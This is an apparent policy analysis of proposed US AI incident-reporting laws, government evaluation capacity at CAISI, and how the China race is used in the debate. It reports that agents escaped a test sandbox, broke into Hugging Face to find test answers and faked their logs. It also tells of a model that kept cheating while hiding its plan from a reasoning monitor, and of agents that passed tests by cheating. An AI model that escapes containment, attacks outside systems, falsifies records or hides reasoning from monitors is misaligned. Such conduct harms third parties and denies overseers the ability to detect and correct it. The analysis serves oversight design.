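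Reporting rules also impose little burden, and people can support them without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Even someone who thinks loss of control is science fiction should want records that could confirm that view. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub where laboratories could tell the government about failures, security breaches and dangerous new capabilities. Two years later Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a mandatory version, the AI Incident Reporting Act. He wants the government to have "the information needed to act quickly" when a system goes wrong, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

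### What developers would have to report

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same four categories but makes two of them much broader. The state laws count stolen model weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, a condition the federal bill omits.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Consequences |
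| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Stolen weights or loss of control causing death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | A state agency | Fines for large developers of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
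| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The same four categories, but stolen weights and loss of control count without any harm | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | Up to $1 million a day for failing to report |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade oversight; theft or credible attempted theft of weights; dangerous cyber, weapons or AI research capabilities; some near misses | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce, who must inform congressional leaders | Up to $2 million a day for failing to report |
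| AI Kill Switch Act | Resisting shutdown; hiding from monitors; loss of control; unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; all outside structured testing | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day for failing to report; a possible order to slow or shut down the system |
| Anthropic's draft | Major incidents | 72 hours for outside evaluators to report an imminent risk | Commerce Department | Commerce could ask a judge to halt the model |

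Some incidents need to be reported sooner than these deadlines require. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Moran's bill would require Commerce to set a faster reporting schedule for imminent or continuing risks.

Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers capabilities as well as events. A developer that found its model could help a novice make a biological weapon would have to report that finding, even if nothing had gone wrong. The bill also covers near misses in which luck, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm. For example, a developer would have to report that its model gave working instructions for a nerve agent to a user who turned out to be a curious student with no wish to make one.

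The bill would give Commerce 180 days to set capability or other thresholds and designate the models that meet them. Because the bill has no fixed compute threshold, it could cover a very efficient model trained with less than 10^26 operations, which the FRONTIER Act could not. But no developer would have to report anything until Commerce had finished the rules.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

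In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an environment with no internet access. Without being told to, agents built on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

The order in which people learned about the incident matters for judging the reporting rules. The dates before 16 July come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

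- In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another.
- On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity had disrupted an internal service. The people in charge of the response did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face told the public that an autonomous AI system had broken in.
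- On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents to the intrusion.
- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part.
- On 26 August, OpenAI published a full technical report, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own.

When Hugging Face disclosed the incident, it had already gone to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an open model that had none. OpenAI had logs showing which model it was, but did not make the connection for another four days.

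Within days, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their own agents had got into outside organisations' systems. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had not disclosed it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had pointed out in July that silence from other developers did not mean they had nothing to disclose. The German case suggests that even a company that has disclosed some incidents may leave others out.

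### Which rules would have covered it

California's law was in force but did not result in a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold".

Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, so the only category that could apply was a model deceiving its developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) break that category into three conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, it must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents' behaviour might meet the first two conditions but was unlikely to meet the third.

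KQED thought the law expressly excluded the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better, because the evaluation tested hacking inside a closed environment and was not designed to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI.

Mission Local reported that, according to METR, the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. METR published this finding, which strengthened the case for deception, more than two weeks after Snow testified. It might not have changed the state's conclusion, since the condition about catastrophic risk would still be hard to meet. But it shows a flaw in the definition, which requires someone to establish that a model was deceptive before the company has to file the report that might help establish it.

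The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the intrusion as a "loss of control". The July text doesn't define that phrase, but agents that leave their environment and attack another company for days without their developer noticing seem to fit any ordinary meaning of it. OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control because it could stop the agents once it found them. That argument is weak, but a definition would settle the matter. The Act would also have applied only if the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has not published how many it used.

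Moran's bill fits best because it covers a model that tries to get unauthorised access to systems, and its exception for evaluations is narrow. The exception applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour was not a sign of what the model would do in deployment. The main uncertainty is whether Commerce would already have designated an unreleased research model.

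The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would probably not have required a report, because its list of incidents excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would not trigger the bill's emergency powers, and the bill's reporting duty uses the same definition of an incident. The exclusion for red-teaming might not apply, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, so a developer would have a good chance of avoiding the duty to report.

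This is awkward for the sponsors, who cited the intrusion when they announced the bill. Timing probably explains it. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026), their draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure. Congress could fix the problem by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

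### When the clock would have started

On 20 July, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents. If the deadlines ran from that day, a report would have been due on 23 July under the FRONTIER Act, on 27 July under Moran's bill and on 4 August under California's 15-day rule. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these rules would have required a report to the government.

The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the unauthorised internet access observed in May during training counts as loss of control, a report was due by early June, about five weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Moran's bill would have required a report at about the same time, with less room to dispute whether one was due.

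An early report might not have prevented the intrusion. The team that noticed the activity didn't understand its full significance, and an official reading a short summary might have understood even less. But if OpenAI had been required to write a report, its lawyers and senior managers would probably have heard about the activity, and some of them might have asked why the agents were online. In a company with thousands of employees, bringing incidents to their attention may be one of the more useful effects of a reporting duty.

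No critical safety incident report under California's law has become public, and there may not have been any. The reports are confidential, and the first official count is not due until January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

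### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was partly a response to that crash. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and looks for patterns. NASA can't punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration can, but it generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days and it involved no accident or crime. The system has received more than two million reports.

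A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It can subpoena records and witnesses, and the Transportation Department must respond to its recommendations within 90 days, though the department does not have to accept them. Keeping crash investigations separate from near-miss reporting lets the government promise confidentiality about near misses and still compel evidence after a crash.

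Aviation has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters, so a report without a name is fairly anonymous. But there are only about five frontier AI laboratories, and an expert could often guess which one a report came from. An AI incident reporting system modelled on NASA's aviation one would need to accept reports from individual employees as well as companies, and to rely more on legal protection than on anonymity.

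The cybersecurity record is less encouraging. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The law left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which organisations and incidents it covered. CISA's 2024 proposal would have applied to more than 300,000 organisations, and many businesses objected. Four years after Congress passed the law, those definitions were still unsettled.

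Moran's bill could run into the same problem, because it also lets an agency decide what is covered. Commerce would deal with far fewer companies, but they have good lawyers and a lot at stake. Congress could remove their incentive to delay the rules by writing a default definition into the bill, such as any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, that would apply until Commerce finished its own.

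The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2022, shows what an investigator can uncover and how easily an administration can get rid of one. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service, and had left an inaccurate public explanation of the cause uncorrected until the board repeatedly asked about it. Without the board, outsiders might have gone on believing that explanation. But the board had no subpoena power, and its authority came from an executive order, not a statute. In January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

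### Why a company might stay quiet

A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. A company that does notice may also decide, on its lawyers' advice, that the event doesn't meet the definition of a reportable incident. A broad definition reduces that problem but produces more trivial reports. With so few developers, an agency should be able to handle some trivial reports, and they would do less damage than a serious incident going unreported.

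The penalty for concealing an incident varies widely. Suppose a large developer conceals one for a year and has a 10% chance of being caught. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum fine would be $365 million, so the expected fine would be up to $36.5 million. Under California's law, if a court treated the concealment as one violation, the maximum would be $1 million and the expected fine up to $100,000. No frontier developer would change its behaviour to avoid a fine that small, although it might worry about its reputation.

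Fear of lawsuits can affect what developers report more than fines do. Florida's attorney general has already used OpenAI's voluntary disclosures against it in court. Moran's bill would address this fear with protections similar to aviation's. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information in it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. A victim could still sue using evidence from other sources.

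These protections would make companies more willing to report, but they may go too far. If a report showed that a company had poor control of its agents, a state could not use that report to impose stricter rules on it. The bill does let agencies use reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" risks to public safety, and a government could argue that new rules do that. A court would have to decide whether such rules count as regulation or prevention. It would be better to keep reports out of damages suits but let regulators use them to write rules.

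Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the state attorneys general who receive incident reports could also sue a developer for breaking the bill's reporting rules. This strengthens enforcement but gives cautious lawyers a reason to put as little as possible in each report.

### Employees who know

Employees are the best check on a company that conceals an incident. An engineer could use the FRONTIER Act's reporting channel, which would be open to the public, but might be fired for it because the July text has no whistleblower protections. Moran's bill and the AI Kill Switch Act also lack them. Anthropic's draft includes them, although Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

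State law fills only part of the gap in whistleblower protection. California's special protections cover only some staff, and New York's act has none. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal channels for reporting risks and on whistleblower protection, according to Tam in *United States*. An engineer's protection may therefore depend on their job and the state where they work.

Leaving these whistleblower protections out of a federal bill is hard to justify. They would cost the government very little, and Obernolte and Lieu themselves introduced a separate AI whistleblower bill in 2025. The main objection is that an employee might leak trade secrets or details of a security flaw. A law can address that by protecting only reports to the government or the company, not to the press.

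Whistleblower protections would not have helped much in the Hugging Face case, at least in May, because the staff who saw the agents online didn't grasp how important this was and so had no reason to blow the whistle. These protections help most when employees understand a danger and their managers want to keep it quiet.

### After the report arrives

The July FRONTIER Act would require an incident report to give the date, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation but would have no subpoena power. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know about the Hugging Face case: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI detected them, and whether there had been earlier warnings. A company could meet the bill's minimum reporting requirements without disclosing any of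 this.

Outsiders waited weeks for OpenAI to answer such questions voluntarily. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report but set no date. The report appeared 36 days after the first disclosure, which is fast by the standards of crash investigations. It was detailed, but OpenAI chose what to include, and members of Congress who asked for key records had little success, according to Mission Local.

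The independent investigation by METR and Redwood was also limited. They examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but much weaker evidence of how OpenAI responded. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation that could cover OpenAI's response, but it relies on general state powers rather than SB 53's reporting system.

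Two of the federal bills would do better. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security investigate and issue subpoenas. After an emergency order, the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records of its activity so that "we actually learn from failures" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*). The duty to preserve evidence should begin with the incident, not the order, because logs can disappear in the days between. Moran's bill also allows subpoenas, but only to check whether a developer complied with the reporting law. Commerce could use them to obtain facts missing from a report, though probably not to examine a company's whole safety culture.

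Someone also has to act on the reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must review every developer's report but need not do anything further. A licensed verifier would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, but only the largest developers must have one. Moran's bill would require Commerce to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. That would make it harder for an official to ignore a report, although Congress is not well placed to contain a runaway agent. It would also help to require the agency to answer each serious report in writing by a deadline, as the Transportation Department must answer the crash investigators.

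Other developers also need the information. The TWA crash happened because one airline's warning did not reach others, and a flaw that lets one company's agents escape may also exist at its rivals. The FRONTIER Act's only regular summary would be an anonymised annual report to the president and Congress, beginning by January 2028. A laboratory could train several models before it learned about a problem from that report. Arnold and Llerena want governments to warn vulnerable companies directly and to share reports with close allies. They also criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal AI use.

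California requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A company that assesses little therefore has little to report. Setting a minimum standard for the assessments would remove the incentive to assess less.

### Fewer reports or better hiding

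Suppose reporting becomes mandatory and the number of reported incidents falls by half in a year. Models may have become safer, or their misbehavior may have become harder to detect.

The number of reports is roughly *N* × *p* × *d* × *r*, where *N* is the number of times a company runs its agents, *p* is the chance that a run involves a serious violation, *d* is the chance that the company detects the violation, and *r* is the chance that it reports a violation it has detected. A million runs with a one-in-10,000 violation rate, 50% detection and 80% reporting would produce 100 violations and 40 reports. If better training halved the violation rate, there would be 50 violations and 20 reports. If the models instead learned to avoid detection and *d* fell to 25%, there would also be 20 reports, but still 100 violations.

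Developers can only train against behaviour they detect, so if a company penalises a model each time a monitor catches it trying to escape, the model may learn not to try, or it may learn to try only when the monitor won't notice. OpenAI researchers saw a similar result in 2025 when they penalised a model for written reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped writing down the plan.

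Mandatory reporting could make this worse by giving companies a legal and commercial reason to make visible incidents disappear quickly. This is a weak argument for keeping reporting voluntary, since companies already want to avoid embarrassing incidents. But it does give regulators reason to collect evidence about detection too, and not to treat a low count as proof of safety. Outside evaluators could secretly plant 100 known violations in a company's test logs and count how many its monitors caught. If the monitors caught 30, the company's reports would probably cover only a small part of the violations that occurred. The detection rate for real violations might be even lower, because a capable model could hide its behaviour better than the evaluators hid the planted violations.

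## Whether the government can do the work

An incident report is useful only if someone in government can tell whether it describes a serious danger. Most of the tiered proposals therefore depend on officials having the staff, money, expertise and legal powers to read reports, run tests and act on the results. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would give this work to the Commerce Department. Its AI testing unit, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year from Congress.

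### Three abilities

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, divides what the government needs into situational awareness, policy agility and incident response.

Situational awareness means knowing what AI systems can do and what that implies for national security. Companies supply most of this information voluntarily, so they can stop. Egan and colleagues describe a frontier developer whose lawyers reportedly advised it not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results could expose it to lawsuits or regulation. Officials also need people who can interpret the information they get. For example, Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI agents, said in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that a test checking only whether an agent booked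 the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

Policy agility is the ability to change the rules quickly when the evidence changes. A typical federal regulation takes two to three years from proposal to final text. During the 180 days the Trump administration spent writing its 2025 AI Action Plan, the length of the software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled. CNAS wants officials to prepare playbooks that set out in advance which legal powers suit each danger and who must be notified.

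The government had no such playbook for Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the June shutdown resulted from a struggle for influence among people close to the president. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision.

Incident response means containing the damage when something goes wrong. CNAS recommends regular exercises with the companies, updated plans at the cybersecurity agency CISA, and a review after each serious incident. This work is at an early stage. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon 2026), a May 2026 paper by two Commerce Department staff, was still "sketching the problem space". The department has since published key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. But plans don't help an agency that can't examine the model. According to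 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

### CAISI's first three years

The Biden administration founded CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described its new character as "pro-innovation, pro-science." The Action Plan then gave it many jobs, including testing frontier models for national security risks and evaluating Chinese ones. This autumn the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

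CAISI's powers have stayed weak. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified evaluations and help with voluntary standards. The agreements do give it valuable access. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed access to models before and after release, and permission to break the companies' terms of service to attack their safeguards. CAISI also chairs a task force that brings in experts from the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and other agencies. But it can't make a developer hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a release.

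CAISI has also had an unstable year. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reported. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports of that order. In October the administration was planning to have three senior CAISI officials work at the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

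CAISI seems to have stopped publishing test results regularly, but it still publishes some work. NIST's website lists CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and CAISI is taking comments until February on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks.

Some people think the move towards the White House could bring CAISI more influence and money, and the events of June suggest that being close to the president matters a great deal. But CAISI would then be a poor check on an administration that wanted to hide a bad result or favor one company. A statute could require CAISI to publish its findings, except for dangerous details, and protect its director from being fired without cause.

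The British equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has no direct regulatory powers either, yet it appears to find more vulnerabilities. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That count may understate CAISI's work, because CAISI shares some results with companies in confidence. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding weaknesses in their defences. The British institute's advantage in resources is clearer, since it has more than three times CAISI's staff and was due to receive about $88 million for fiscal 2026.

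### What the proposals would pay for

Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, the same amount as in the two previous years. A loan from a federal technology fund raises the total to about $15 million. The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The increase would pay for 34 new posts. NIST prepared this request before Mythos came out.

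CNAS recommended $59.2 million a year. IFP estimated, task by task, that a limited version of CAISI able to run basic evaluations would cost $26 million, and one able to do everything in the Action Plan would cost $84 million. In a later report on automated AI research, IFP called $84 million and 184 staff a minimum, because managing a sudden acceleration in AI progress would take substantially more.

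| Proposal | Money per year | What it would support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2026 funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | CAISI as it is |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | CAISI with a permanent legal basis |
| Administration's 2027 request | $27 million | 34 more posts |
| CNAS | $59.2 million | CAISI as the lead agency on AI risks |
| IFP | At least $84 million | 184 staff, some of them placed inside companies |
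| June draft of the Great American AI Act | $100 million | CAISI outside NIST, also licensing verifiers |
| July FRONTIER Act | No money appropriated | A new Under Secretary and office |

The June draft authorises $100 million, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill. The July FRONTIER Act would therefore need a second vote before its Under Secretary could hire many people, while its 180-day deadlines for writing rules would already be running.

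Rep. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the AI Security and Innovation Act, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year. His bill provides only $20 million because House rules limit how much it can authorise. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported him. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same committee that CAISI could use more resources. Both parties and the White House support more funding, so money is probably the easiest part of the problem to fix.

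Congress could also charge the developers. Five companies sharing an $84 million budget would pay about $17 million each. That is roughly half a percent of the average of $3.3 billion a year that a developer must spend to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The fee would have to be compulsory and set by law, so that no company could threaten to withhold it after a bad evaluation.

Hiring would still be hard. Under NIST's 2027 request, an AI evaluations scientist would earn $143,913 or $169,279 a year. In November 2025, a job on OpenAI's evaluation team paid between $200,000 and $370,000, plus shares. IFP suggests using special federal pay scales for senior researchers, and Kratsios wants experts to come for short tours of duty. Short tours would bring in current knowledge, but people who expect to return to a lab may hesitate to offend it. Barring them for a year or so from working for any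 company they had evaluated would help, though it would also deter some good candidates.

### Who should employ the experts

Government evaluators don't need to win a developer's business, and they have access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. CNAS argues that some national security risks can't be thoroughly assessed without government expertise and classified data. But government evaluators are poorly paid and subject to political control. A federally funded research centre, a non-profit body that works closely with an agency, could supply more specialists who have access to sensitive government data.

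Private verifiers can pay more than the government and try different methods. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Joining would be optional, but developers that joined would get protection from tort lawsuits (claims for damages) when customers misused their models. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to use verifiers.

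Tort protection could give developers a strong incentive to get certified. If a developer faces a 2% chance each year of a $10 billion judgment over misuse, its expected loss is $200 million a year. It would gladly spend $50 million on certification and better safeguards to avoid that loss. But victims would lose the right to sue a certified developer for this kind of harm, so the arrangement is fair only if certification makes misuse less likely.

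The main fear is that verifiers will compete to be lenient, as Bullock fears Illinois's auditors will. Suppose one verifier demands $80 million in new safeguards and another demands $10 million, and both certificates give the same legal protection. A company that cares only about cost will choose the second, and the first verifier will have to relax its demands or lose customers. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them.

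The FRONTIER Act's main penalty for a lenient verifier, the loss of its licence, may come too late to affect behaviour. If lax safeguards have a 1% chance of causing a visible disaster each year, a lenient verifier has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Regulators would have to catch leniency earlier, for instance by repeating a sample of each verifier's tests. Congress could also have the government assign verifiers to developers, which would remove most of a verifier's reason to please developers. Both remedies require capable officials, so the government would need fewer experts with private verification, but it would still need some.

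Outside assessors already work inside some AI companies by agreement. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

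These arrangements took weeks to set up, whereas a statute would take years, and the assessors can see what no public document would show. But as the Associated Press points out, the companies can limit the assessors' access or end the evaluations. The agreed scope can also exclude the most important question, as when the Hugging Face investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards. A law could keep the good features of these agreements and remove the companies' control by guaranteeing access, limiting redactions to trade secrets and dangerous details, and forbidding a company to dismiss an assessor without the government's consent.

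All three approaches also draw on the same small group of specialists. METR, for example, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and is also one of CAISI's research partners. If Congress created a market for licensed verifiers while CAISI was trying to hire a hundred people, the verifiers would probably outbid CAISI for them. This is another reason to start with one strong public team, as ARI proposes, and let it use outside assessors for particular jobs.

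### How many evaluations in a quarter

The second quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea of the workload. At least six models came out that CAISI might have needed to test:

- Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April
- OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also in the spring
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that CAISI evaluated in April
- Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in early June, counted here as one model
- GLM-5.2, on 16 June
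- OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on 26 June

This is a minimum, since it leaves out Google, Meta and xAI. In a busier quarter, five laboratories might each produce two models. A stricter law that required tests both before internal use and before release, as the SAFE AI Act would, would then require 20 evaluations.

No official figure exists for the work needed to evaluate a model, so the figures here are assumptions. A thorough evaluation might take eight people six weeks, or 48 person-weeks, and a quick one might take four people three weeks, or 12 person-weeks. If each person has 11 working weeks in a quarter after holidays and training, the staff needed is the number of evaluations that quarter times the person-weeks for each, divided by 11.

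| Evaluations in the quarter | Staff for quick evaluations | Staff for thorough ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 7 | 26 |
| 20 | 22 | 87 |

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. Twenty-six people would cost about $9 million a year, nearly all of CAISI's regular funding. Eighty-seven would cost about $30 million, slightly more than the administration requested for all of CAISI in 2027.

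These figures cover only running the tests. IFP allots $13.7 million a year to monitoring AI and running evaluations, but $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards. Releases also come in clusters. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 appeared ten days apart, and an agency staffed for the average pace of releases would have to rush one of the tests or make a company wait.

Automation could reduce the number of staff needed. CAISI has built a system that automatically searches for successful attacks on a model. But people still have to read the results, since a badly written question can make a model fail a test, and CAISI researchers have found that agents sometimes pass by cheating.

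NIST's own plans are far more modest than either case. It expects to publish four reports on frontier models in 2027 at current funding and eight with the increase. CAISI may test more models than it reports on, but developers released more models in one spring quarter than NIST expects to cover in a year at current funding. So CAISI could probably do quick checks of the most important models now, but it would need several times its present staff to run the SAFE AI Act's system.

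### Whether the law should wait

One response to these numbers is that Congress should build up the agencies before regulating. A law that nobody can administer might be worse than none, because the public would assume someone was checking. Approval rules carry the greatest risk, because an overworked office would have to either delay useful models or approve them without proper review.

But an agency can't easily learn to oversee companies that tell it nothing. Reporting duties would help build the missing expertise. Officials who read incident reports would learn which failures are common and which tests to develop, and they could show Congress which incidents they lacked the staff to follow up. A small team could start this work because there are few frontier laboratories.

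The Action Plan gave CAISI many more jobs in July 2025, but the agency's regular funding for the following year stayed at $10 million. The plan only made recommendations, and an agency with duties in a statute has a stronger claim on the budget. Even so, supporters of the FRONTIER Act should not assume that new duties will bring more money.

The sensible order is to start with the measures that require the least government work. Incident reports, published safety frameworks and whistleblower protections could begin within months, while CAISI or a new office hired evaluators. Once it had enough staff, that office could begin licensing verifiers and blocking releases. Congress would need to set a deadline for starting this second stage, because an administration that disliked the law could otherwise postpone it indefinitely by not hiring anyone.

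## How the race with China is used in the argument

Opponents of AI rules often warn that slowing American developers would give China the lead. Supporters of rules now cite China almost as often. Both sides assume that the United States is in a strategic competition with China and would suffer badly if it lost. Which policy that assumption supports depends on further claims about how rules affect speed and security, and about how China would respond.

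### Five arguments from one premise

Each of these arguments adds its own premises to the shared one.

1. Rules slow American companies, and a slower company is more likely to lose to a Chinese rival. The government should therefore avoid rules where it can. President Trump took this position in his order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register, which says that to win, companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".
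2. Complying with fifty sets of state rules takes more time than complying with one. Congress should therefore pass a single national standard. Trump's order makes this argument too, and so did Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, on 4 June 2026.
3. A country can't stay ahead if rivals can steal its models or if its own public turns against them. Oversight of the largest developers reduces both dangers, so Congress should require it. Houchin reached this conclusion on 23 July 2026, in the FRONTIER Act sponsors' release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, though she didn't spell out the premises.
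4. Safety work takes time, and a country with a longer lead has more time to spare. Export controls lengthen the lead. The government should therefore tighten them and use the extra time to manage the risks. IFP argued this in August 2026.
5. Countries that think they are racing take less care, and an accident with a very powerful system could harm both of them. They should therefore seek restraint, or an agreement that each can verify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), published in October, concludes that China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting such a race.

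The case for avoiding rules is strongest when China is close behind, because even a short delay could then let China take the lead. On 8 June, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the US lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). But the administration has not followed the argument consistently. Four days after Sacks spoke, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. In his order, Trump also objects only to "cumbersome" regulation, so opponents of a duty to report stolen model weights would still need to show that it is cumbersome.

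The complaint about fifty rulebooks is an objection to duplication, which a strict national law would end just as well as a lax one. The complaint is therefore not a basis for deciding how demanding the national standard should be. Trump's order calls for a "minimally burdensome" standard because of the general case against rules, not because of duplication.

The case for oversight depends on a link between guardrails and staying ahead of China, and security is the clearest link. IFP warns that China could quickly erase the American lead by stealing model weights, and that AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from doing so. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for securing their weights, so at least one of its requirements plausibly helps the US in the race.

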